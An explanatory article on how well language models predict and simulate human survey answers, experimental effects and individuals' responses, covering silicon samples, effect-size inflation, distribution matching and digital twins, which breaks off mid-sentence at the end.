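# How accurately language models represent human psychology and behaviour

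## How a model trained on text learns about people

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of words, most of them written by people, adjusting it until it predicts well how each passage continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The text is full of people who want things, believe things, argue and make decisions, so a model that predicts it well learns a good deal about human psychology, even though nobody sets out to teach it the subject. Social scientists now use models to answer surveys in place of human respondents, developers test chatbots on simulated users, and psychologists use models to estimate people's personalities from their writing. These uses depend on how accurate the model's knowledge is, and a model can be accurate about a population but wrong about most of the individuals in it. Developers did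 not write this knowledge into the model and have no simple way to inspect it.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define for a stretch of T tokens as the average negative log-probability of the actual next token:

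L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over every position in the stretch. With natural logarithms, a position adds 0.69 to the sum if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes, in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

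Learning grammar and plain facts accounts for much of the fall in a model's loss, but learning psychology also lowers it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. Reference letters are usually warm, so a model that had learned only which words tend to appear together might give "lukewarm" a probability of 0.02 as the description of David's letter, for a loss of 3.9 if that is the next word. A model that takes account of what David wants might give it 0.4, for a loss of 0.9. The model also has to take account of Linda's false belief to predict what she says to David afterwards. She will probably thank him, because she still thinks he helped her.

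The author of a text matters in the same way as the characters. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia whose contributors disagree. One group believes one set of propositions, a second believes a different set, and a third believes both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article has one unnamed author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by someone in the first group contains only that group's beliefs. To predict the later sentences of an article, a model therefore has to infer from the early ones which group the author belongs to. Text on the web poses the same problem, with less clearly defined groups. To predict the rest of a page that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to guess what else a person with that opinion believes, however rare the opinion is.

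Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this into a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z the unseen state of the person speaking, meaning that person's emotions, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The probability of an utterance is an average over all the speakers who might be producing it, weighted by how well each speaker fits the text so far. The average covers a wide range of people after one bland sentence, but only a few after ten pages of a diary. The training text doesn't include z, so the model has to infer it. The formula describes an ideal that a model would reach only with representative text and complete training. Andreas argues only that models sometimes form partial, approximate versions of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that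 these affect the text the models generate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the common objection that a next-token predictor cannot contain anything as elaborate as a model of people confuses the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. This seems right, but it shows only that a network could contain a model of a person's motives, not that it does. Many internal mechanisms, some of them shallow, could produce a low loss, and only examining the network can tell them apart.

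### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. It takes most of the computing power and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or list more questions, as an exam paper would.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. In preference alignment, people (or other models) compare two possible responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Marks and colleagues describe the result as a single character, the Assistant, whose traits post-training refines and whose words the model continues to predict. Kang and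 colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality in z, in the formula above, largely independent of the text so far, so the model uses the same voice whatever the context. Companies want this consistency in an assistant, but it makes it harder to get the model to answer as a retired farmer or a bored teenager.

A base model may already have been trained on some assistant-style responses, because pretraining and post-training are not always cleanly separated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete training recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe includes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training. About 6 percent of those tokens are instructions with responses, and a further share is worked reasoning.

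Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower dataset, such as legal documents or records of human choices, and changes its weights. Prompting gives the model a text to respond to and changes only its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing that text. A model's general knowledge of jealousy is stored in its weights, but anything it has inferred about David from the story in its prompt exists only in its activations. To find out what a model has inferred about someone, researchers therefore read information from its activations, copy them between runs or alter them.

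### What text records about people, and what it omits

Language models train on a far wider range of text than almost anyone has read. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent come from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic documents and 6.9 percent from computer code. Other collections add books, film subtitles and chat logs.

These kinds of text carry different information about people. In forum posts and reviews, people state their opinions, and in arguments they also give their reasons and respond to objections. In fiction, a narrator can report both what a character privately wants and what the character does about it, which ordinary conversation rarely provides. Survey reports give percentages for whole populations. Psychology papers describe experiments, often with the exact wording of the questions and the share of people who chose each answer.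 These papers complicate any test of a model's knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin warn of data contamination, where test material appears in the training text. A model that gives the typical human answer to a famous psychology question may only be reproducing an answer from its training text.

What training text leaves out is at least as important as what it contains. People buy groceries, avoid a neighbour or give up on a form halfway through, and they write about almost none of it. When they do write about their behaviour, faulty memory and vanity can make the account more flattering than what happened. Some text does record what people actually did, but developers have good reason to remove it. Ettinger and colleagues filtered personal information out of their academic documents, and they gave a bank statement as an example of something a model should clearly not train on.

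Some people also write far more than others. Jurafsky and Martin point out that authors from the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training text. Developers then select from this text for reasons that have little to do with representing humanity. Jurafsky and Martin note that filters for offensive language wrongly flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English documents. They also raised the share of web pages about science and software, because small trial models did better on benchmark tests with that mix.

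Text also leaves out the process behind a choice. Someone may write "I took the safe option because I hate losing", but that sentence leaves out their hesitation, their second look at the numbers and the comparison they never put into words. The reason they give may also differ from the real one.

Finally, writing loses the situation in which people speak. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, make this exact. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, and the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the utterance is known splits into two parts:

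H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the ambiguity that would remain even for a listener who was present. The second is the information that the context would add beyond the words themselves. Cheng and Cotterell use an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to ask for one. If builders shouted the word equally often as a request and as a warning, someone who had only the word could guess the meaning correctly at most half the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove a general limit of this kind for any representation of an utterance, including the activations of a perfect model with unlimited training text.

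How much this limits real models depends on what counts as context. In the proof, C covers everything outside the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, and a model that reads a whole chapter has much of that. The limit matters much more for a stray remark than for a novel whose narrator describes the building site. Post-training also adds human judgments of which responses succeed, which raw text lacks.

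### Predicting, simulating, representing and resembling

People who say that a language model "understands" human psychology may mean, for example, that it predicts people, simulates them, represents them internally, or resembles them. These four claims are often confused. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing using models to assess people, using them to simulate people, and studying the models' own psychology, since each needs its own standard of evidence.

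Suppose Ruth can either take $50 for certain or toss a coin for $120 or nothing. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but Ruth is $50 short on rent due tomorrow, so she takes the sure money.

A model predicts Ruth's choice if it gives that choice a high probability, and it may do this without representing anything about her. Psychology papers contain many problems of this type, so a model could have learned that most people take the certain amount over the coin toss, and apply that to everyone. Changing the story exposes this shortcut. If Ruth is 120 dollars short and a smaller sum is no use to her, she has reason to toss the coin, but a model relying on the shortcut still predicts the safe choice.

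To simulate Ruth, a model has to produce her behaviour as it would unfold, including what she says as she weighs the offer, what she picks, and how she answers when someone raises the prize to 200 dollars. A simulation can be fluent but wrong. For example, the model might write a convincing monologue about the rent in which Ruth talks herself into a gamble she would actually refuse. A system that outputs only "90 percent likely to take the 50 dollars" may predict her choice very well without simulating her. Marks and colleagues stress that a character in generated text is different from the model that generates it, so a monologue in which Ruth worries about money does not imply that the model is worried about money.

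A model represents the fact that Ruth needs 50 dollars by tomorrow if some pattern in its activations carries that information and the model uses the pattern to produce its output. The model can still forecast her behaviour wrongly. For example, it might use the pattern to respond to Ruth sympathetically but predict that she will gamble, because it gives too much weight to the higher average. Whether a model forecasts correctly is therefore only weak evidence of whether it represents her need.

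The most ambitious claim is that a model resembles people, either because it makes the same choices they do or because it also reaches them by a similar process. Predicting people well does not establish either kind of resemblance. A model could correctly predict that a cautious person will take sure money over a gamble, yet always choose the gamble itself. It could also share the common preference for sure money and wrongly predict that someone who loves to bet will take it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) argues that representing desperation helps a model predict a desperate character's decisions, but that such a representation does not imply that the model feels anything.

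Testing these claims requires three statistical terms. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It ignores level, so predictions that are all 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with the truth. Explained variance is the share of the differences between people, or between questions, that the predictions account for. For the best straight-line fit, it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25 percent. A baseline is a simple rule that a model must beat before its accuracy means much. If 80 people in 100 take the sure 50 dollars, the rule "everyone takes it" is right 80 percent of the time without using any information about Ruth.

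## Predicting how groups answer surveys and respond to experiments

Suppose a health agency wants to know how willing Americans are to get a flu shot, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether a message about protecting grandparents makes them more willing. A model's group-level accuracy is how well it predicts results like these for a population, whether or not it is right about any particular member. It covers three quantities. The average is the mean answer, or the share of people who choose each option. The spread is how far people's answers lie from the average, usually measured with the standard deviation. The treatment effect is how much the message changes the average answer. Researchers measure it by randomly choosing who sees the message, then subtracting the average answer of those who did not see it from the average of those who did.

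A model can correctly predict a group's average answer, the spread of its answers or a treatment effect while getting the others wrong. If every simulated American answers 5, the average may be right, but the spread is zero. If the simulated answers are one point too high both with and without the message, both averages are wrong, but the difference between them, which is the treatment effect, is right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why treatment effects may be easier to predict. The prompt contains the message, while a correct average depends on how traits and opinions combine across a population, and prompts leave most of that out.

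### From a profile to an effect

The idea of a "silicon sample" goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in place of groups of American voters. They defined algorithmic fidelity as how accurately a model reflects a human subpopulation. One of their minimum criteria was that the model's answers be indistinguishable from human ones, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*.

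The procedure has changed little since. A researcher starts with a set of profiles, either copied from real survey respondents or drawn to match the population's mix of ages, regions and so on. A program inserts each profile into a prompt. For the American questions in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) told the model that it was simulating a single person and listed that person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. They then gave the question with its options and asked for one letter or number in reply. For an experiment, the prompt also includes whatever the participants read. With 1,000 profiles, half the prompts might include the flu message and half leave it out. If the answers average 4.8 with the message and 4.5 without it, the simulated treatment effect is 0.3 points.

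*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) put each simulated person through both versions of an experiment in separate sessions, so the two groups had exactly the same members. No human experiment can do this, because a person who has read a message can't go back to not having read it.

Researchers can also describe a study to a model and ask it to predict the result, without simulating participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested this on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, was 0.07.

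### Seventy American experiments

A model might predict the results of a single experiment well by luck. Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had filed their plans before collecting data. The team had GPT-4 simulate how representative Americans would respond to the materials in each condition, then computed treatment effects from the simulated answers.

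The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different version of the archive with 476 effects. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the data that the team released with the *Nature* paper and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants, which is a demanding comparison because pooling cancels out much of the error in individual guesses. The economist Steve Bickley notes in an account of the study that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

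GPT-4's training data might have included the results. To test this, the team separately analysed studies that nobody had published or posted online before that data ended. The correlation remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, so GPT-4 wasn't reproducing results it had been trained on. Its training data probably did include many similar experiments, but human experts also generalise from past experiments, and this is a legitimate way to forecast.

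The predictions ranked the treatments well but systematically overestimated their effects by a factor of about two. Bickley reports that accuracy was also somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Accurate ranking is enough for some uses, including harmful ones. The team found that GPT-4 could help identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, even though such a model may refuse to write them.

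Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, such as 20 text messages meant to get people to the gym, and measures the same outcome for each. Since experts designed all of the messages to work, the messages' effects may be similar and hard to rank.

How much does the error in size matter? Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a rule that predicts an effect of zero every time. They used a skill score:

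skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of always predicting zero)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the rule. GPT-4's raw predictions scored only 0.10, despite the correlation of 0.81. When Shao and colleagues multiplied each study's predictions by a correction factor estimated from the other studies, the score rose to 0.66. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained most of the information needed to predict the effects, but a user needs some human results to correct their scale.

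The same comparison shows that "matching" a human result can be weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because many real effects are small and a model that ignores the treatment will often come close to them. Shao and colleagues counted a match when a statistical test put the prediction within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects, but a simulation that ignored the treatments and had the same level of random noise would have matched about 61. Better evidence for GPT-4 is that it matched 16 effects that the zero rule did not, whereas that simulation would have matched fewer than two of them.

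### Why narrow answers make effects look large

Researchers usually report an effect size, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them:

effect size = (average with treatment − average without) / standard deviation

This makes results from different scales comparable, but it also makes the effect size depend on how much people's answers vary. Suppose the flu message raises willingness by 0.3 points among real people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which researchers consider small. Now suppose a model predicts the 0.3-point rise exactly, but its simulated people's answers vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect size becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, three times the real one.

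Overestimated effects can lead researchers to recruit too few people. A study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but only about 44 for an effect of 0.6. If a simulation predicted 0.6 and the true effect were 0.2, a team that trusted the simulation would recruit 44 people per group and probably miss the effect.

The narrow spread of GPT-4's answers can't explain all of its overestimation. Shao and colleagues divided both the predicted and the real effects by the spread of the human answers, and the predictions still scored badly before rescaling. GPT-4 must therefore also have exaggerated the differences between experimental groups. One possible reason is that a treatment takes up much of a short prompt, while a real participant reads it during a day full of other concerns.

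Newer models don't always overestimate experimental effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, simulate two experiments that told people how widely others shared their concern about climate change. In one, participants learned that 79 percent of their fellow Americans favoured trying to fight global warming. The team's preregistered tests found no overestimation. On one set of questions, about what people believe others do and think, real participants' answers shifted by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated participants' answers by only 0.065. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after seeing the data, so it needs replicating, but it suggests that no single correction factor will suit every model and question.

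The best calibrated predictions so far come from direct forecasting. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also fitted a line relating the reported effects to the forecasts. The slope was between 0.86 and 0.90 for Astra and two Anthropic models. A slope of 1 would be ideal, and forecasts twice the size of the reported effects would give about 0.5.

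The uncertainty estimates from Vivalt's models were also fairly accurate. The range given for each effect was meant to contain the true result 80 percent of the time, and did so about that often. It's hard to say how much of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from better models and how much from asking for a forecast instead of simulating a crowd, because Vivalt's studies also differ from the American survey experiments.

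### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

The narrowness comes partly from the question researchers ask the model. Suppose 60 percent of retired farmers favour a law. If a researcher asks how one particular retired farmer would answer, the best guess is "favour", and it is the same for every other retired farmer. A model that gives the best guess 1,000 times produces a unanimous population, even if it has learned that 40 percent disagree.

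Chen and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of asking for the probability of each option. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from a wave of the World Values Survey that covered 63 countries. They measured the gap between simulated and human answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the farmers' case, a unanimous simulation of a 60–40 split would score 0.24.

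On the American questions, single answers scored between 0.056 and 0.090, while stated probabilities scored between 0.011 and 0.023, very close to the human distribution. On the international questions, single answers scored between 0.23 and 0.38, and stated probabilities scored between 0.037 and 0.046 for the three larger models. The smallest model, Llama 8B, failed to give valid probabilities 85 percent of the time on the international questions, so this remedy works only with a fairly capable model.

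A model can match the overall distribution of answers without matching which answers go together in one person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point of a rating scale and writes no text. Averaged over respondents, the probabilities were much closer to the human distribution than rounded answers were. But 33 of 47 ordinary models in the same study reproduced the correlations between questions better than any decision model did. A likely reason is that an ordinary model writes its answers one after another and can keep them consistent, while a decision model gives each question a separate distribution.

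Models also predict distributions better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers saw 12 promotions for instant noodles. The experiment and its data were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. Most models predicted well which brand people would choose under each promotion, with a correlation as high as 0.957. They were much worse at predicting how many packs people would buy. The best model's average quantities rose and fell across promotions much as people's did, but its distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as a baseline distribution, which was pooled from all the human answers and used for every promotion. Asking a model to reason before it answered made its distributions worse.

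Training can also widen the range of answers models give. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on past participants' responses, which brought the simulated distributions closer to human ones.

### Groups that differ too much

A simulated population can vary too little within groups and too much between them. Chen and colleagues measured this by calculating how much of the variation in answers was explained by group differences, such as those in political leaning, education or country. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 percent in the simulations. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, answers differed between education levels by less than 5 percentage points among real respondents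 and by 74 points among simulated ones.

This is again partly because any difference between groups explains more of the variation when people within each group are alike. But the raw gaps were also too wide. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. The simulation misidentified the group with the strongest view in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Sonnet exaggerated the gaps more than the smaller Haiku did.

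Models exaggerate some differences between groups but not others. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) changed one detail of a simulated Lithuanian employee at a time. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, somewhat less than the real difference of 0.44. Perhaps models exaggerate most when a trait such as party or nationality comes with a familiar stereotype, and there isn't much of a stereotype about managers' attitudes to workplace change.

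### Telling simulated respondents from real ones

That Lithuanian study, from August 2026, was a broader audit of 37 models. The human data came from 263 employees who answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, education, role and the size of the organisation, and had it fill in the whole questionnaire as each one.

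They then trained a simple classifier to tell the simulated questionnaires from the real ones, and its median AUC was 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen simulated questionnaire a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 37 models failed to meet Argyle and colleagues' standard that nobody should be able to tell simulated answers from real ones. One giveaway was that each simulated employee used too little of the scale. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 across the questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for a real person's.

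A classifier can pick up on differences that don't matter for a given use, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a statistical model on simulated employees and used it to predict outcomes for real ones. Its R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The same kind of model trained on real employees had an R² of 0.28.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored each sample on its overall resemblance to the human data. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which is only a formula that generates new answers with the same distributions and correlations as other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89. But in their October follow-up, after revising the scoring, they found that a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models. With so few people, the score can't show whether a good model is better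 or worse than a fresh human sample, and the classifier is stronger evidence that something is wrong.

The follow-up also tested whether the problem is going away. It added newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release did not score higher than its predecessors by more than chance would explain in any of the ten lines, and it scored lower in five.

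### Finding effects that people do not show

A false positive here is an effect that appears in simulated data but not in people. The flu example shows how answers that vary too little produce false positives. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of 0.3 points is only 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers would not call it significant. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference is 4.2 times its standard error, well past the usual threshold of about 2. A researcher can also cheaply generate 100,000 simulated respondents, and in a sample that large, even a trivial quirk of the model becomes statistically significant.

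Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychological experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0 percent of the main effects but only 47.0 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. It also produced significant effects in many cases where the original study had found none. In the Lithuanian audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven indirect effects (one attitude affecting an outcome through another) that the human data did not support. Four were significant in the simulated data.

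Even GPT-4's strong results on the 70 American experiments are less impressive by this standard. Of the 156 hypothesised effects, 93 were not significant in people, so always predicting "not significant" would be right 93 times. GPT-4 was right 91 or 110 times, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated its margin of error. A simulated effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect exists, though it is a reason to run a study.

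### Beyond the United States

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from American participants answering in English, the people that training text covers best. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the gap between simulated and human distributions was roughly two to four times larger on the international questions than on the American ones. The models were also worse at predicting individuals' answers to the international questions. The best model tied with a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually answer on the American questions, but the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones. These differences may partly reflect question format as well as nationality, because many of the international questions use ten-point scales, which are harder to predict for any population than the two to four options on the American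 questions.

*Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes for 319 published field experiments. It was right about 78 percent of the time, but less often for studies of gender and studies done in non-Western countries. Because the experiments had already been published, GPT-4 may have memorized some of the results during training.

### Using predictions alongside human data

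Many researchers now propose combining simulated data with human data. The simplest way is to use simulations to decide which experiments are worth running. Zhu and colleagues tested this on foreign-policy experiments in which people made decisions alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. Simulations of the same people with GPT-4o led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three individual experiments, and the effect had the right direction in five of six group comparisons. These results are promising, but the evidence is thin. Random guessing would get at least five of six directions right about 11 percent of the time, and one of the scenarios, about saving lives in an epidemic, closely follows a famous problem in psychology.

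A more ambitious approach puts the predictions into the estimate itself. Suppose n people answer a question, and a model predicts the answers of those same people and of N others. Write Y for a real answer and f for a predicted one. The combined estimate of the average is

estimate = (average of f over the N others) + (average of Y − f over the n people)

The second term measures the model's error on real people and removes it. For example, the model's predictions for 10,000 people might average 5.1. If it predicted an average of 5.0 for 200 people who actually answered, and their real average was 4.5, then the model is 0.5 too high and the corrected estimate is 4.6. The correction works even for a badly biased model, provided the 200 people are a random sample of the same population. To estimate a treatment effect, researchers calculate one corrected estimate for people who saw the message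 and another for people who did not, then subtract the second from the first.

The method protects against bias, but it helps only if the predictions reduce the uncertainty of the result. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several versions of the method do this, and how to divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. In the best case, with unlimited predictions and an ideal weight on them, adding predictions is equivalent to multiplying the number of human participants by 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance between individuals that the model explains. A model that explains half of the variance would then double the effective sample, while one that explains 13 percent would increase it by only 15 percent.

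The gains in practice have been small. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports a test of the method on two trials, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. The researchers combined the real outcomes of 1,657 Swedish participants and 45 Ghanaian villages with a model's predictions for another part of each trial, whose real outcomes they had held back. In Sweden, the best model increased the effective sample size by up to 15 percent, GPT-4o by 11 percent, and the others by no more than 3 percent. In Ghana, no gain was distinguishable from zero. The method depends on how well a model predicts how individuals differ from the average, so a model that predicts every group average correctly may still contribute almost nothing.

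## Predicting what one particular person will answer

Individual-level accuracy is how well a model's predictions match the way one person differs from the average. It matters when someone wants a stand-in for a specific person, for example to answer the questions a survey respondent skipped or to negotiate on a client's behalf. Researchers usually study it with digital twins, which are language models that receive a real person's earlier answers, or an interview with them, and predict their other answers.

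Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts a particular person's answers. People's answers to a question are often similar, so a model can come close to one person's answer just by predicting the typical answer.

### The parts of an answer

Suppose person p answers question i on occasion t. The answer has four parts:

answer = μᵢ + θₚ + γₚᵢ + εₚᵢₜ

The item mean, μᵢ, is the average human answer to the question. The person's general tendency, θₚ, accounts for some people giving higher answers than others to almost everything. The person's stable response to this particular question, γₚᵢ, is what remains of their lasting view after subtracting the general tendency. The noise, εₚᵢₜ, is what would change if the same person answered again a few weeks later, perhaps because of mood, indecision or a misread word. The last three parts add up to the person's deviation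 from the item mean.

In this invented example, three people rate from 0 to 100 how willing they are to get a flu shot and how much they would enjoy a camping trip.

| Person | Question | Item mean | General tendency | Response to this question | Noise | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Flu shot | 70 | +6 | +10 | −3 | 83 |
| Omar | Flu shot | 70 | 0 | −14 | +2 | 58 |
| Tess | Flu shot | 70 | −6 | +4 | +1 | 69 |
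| Maya | Camping | 40 | +6 | −10 | +1 | 37 |
| Omar | Camping | 40 | 0 | +14 | −4 | 50 |
| Tess | Camping | 40 | −6 | −4 | +3 | 33 |

Suppose a model predicts 70 for everyone on the flu shot and 40 for everyone on camping. Its average error is 7.7 points, so its accuracy, measured as 100 minus the average error, is 92.3. The correlation between its six predictions and the six answers is 0.86. Both scores are high even though the model has no information about Maya, Omar or Tess.

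Suppose a second model's predictions are all exactly 12 points too high. Its accuracy is only 88, although it predicts perfectly how the three people differ.

A better measure subtracts the item mean from both the answers and the predictions before comparing them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations:

share of deviations explained = Corr²(answer − μᵢ, prediction − μᵢ)

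The first model predicts a deviation of zero for everyone, so it explains nothing. The second explains 100 percent.

### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early digital twins. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for a different project. The interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. To predict a person's answers, the team put that person's whole interview transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

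The twins chose the same answer as the people they modelled on 68.85 percent of the survey questions. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their first answers 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's widely quoted result of 85 percent.

The division is reasonable in principle, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict answers that people would not repeat themselves. But a twin still gets credit for giving the typical answer. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent on the same measure.

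A model could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, two of her answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time. The retest is a useful yardstick, but a ratio of 100 percent would not mean that a model had captured everything stable about a person.

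### Twins built from 500 survey answers

The interview transcripts are private, so other researchers can't build twins from them. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released a public alternative called Twin-2K-500. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, including many classic experiments on biases in judgment. A final session repeated 88 of the questions, and the twins had to predict those answers from the rest of each person's record.

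For yes-or-no questions, accuracy was the share of matching answers. For numerical questions, it was one minus the ratio of the error to the range of the scale. The twins scored 71.72 percent, compared with 81.72 percent for the participants' own retest and 59.17 percent for random guessing. The twins' score was 88 percent of the retest score, close to the figure from the interviews.

Many of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from online privacy to hiring algorithms. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate on average, compared with 74.6 percent for a model given only demographic details and 73.4 percent for one given no information about the person. The answers to 500 questions therefore improved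 accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over having no information.

The team also calculated a correlation across participants for each outcome. Knowing the item mean can't raise this correlation, because the mean is the same for everyone who answers the question. The average correlation was 0.197 for the full twins, equivalent to explaining about 4 percent of the differences between people, and 0.145 for twins given only demographics. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlations in the interview study came from comparing each person's answers across questions, where knowing the item means helps a great deal.

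Still, the full records contained useful information that was barely reflected in the accuracy scores. On a question about feeling a lack of control, replacing demographics with the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2 to 90.7 percent. The twins' answers matched differences in how much control people felt much better, but were hardly any closer to the answers people gave.

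Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

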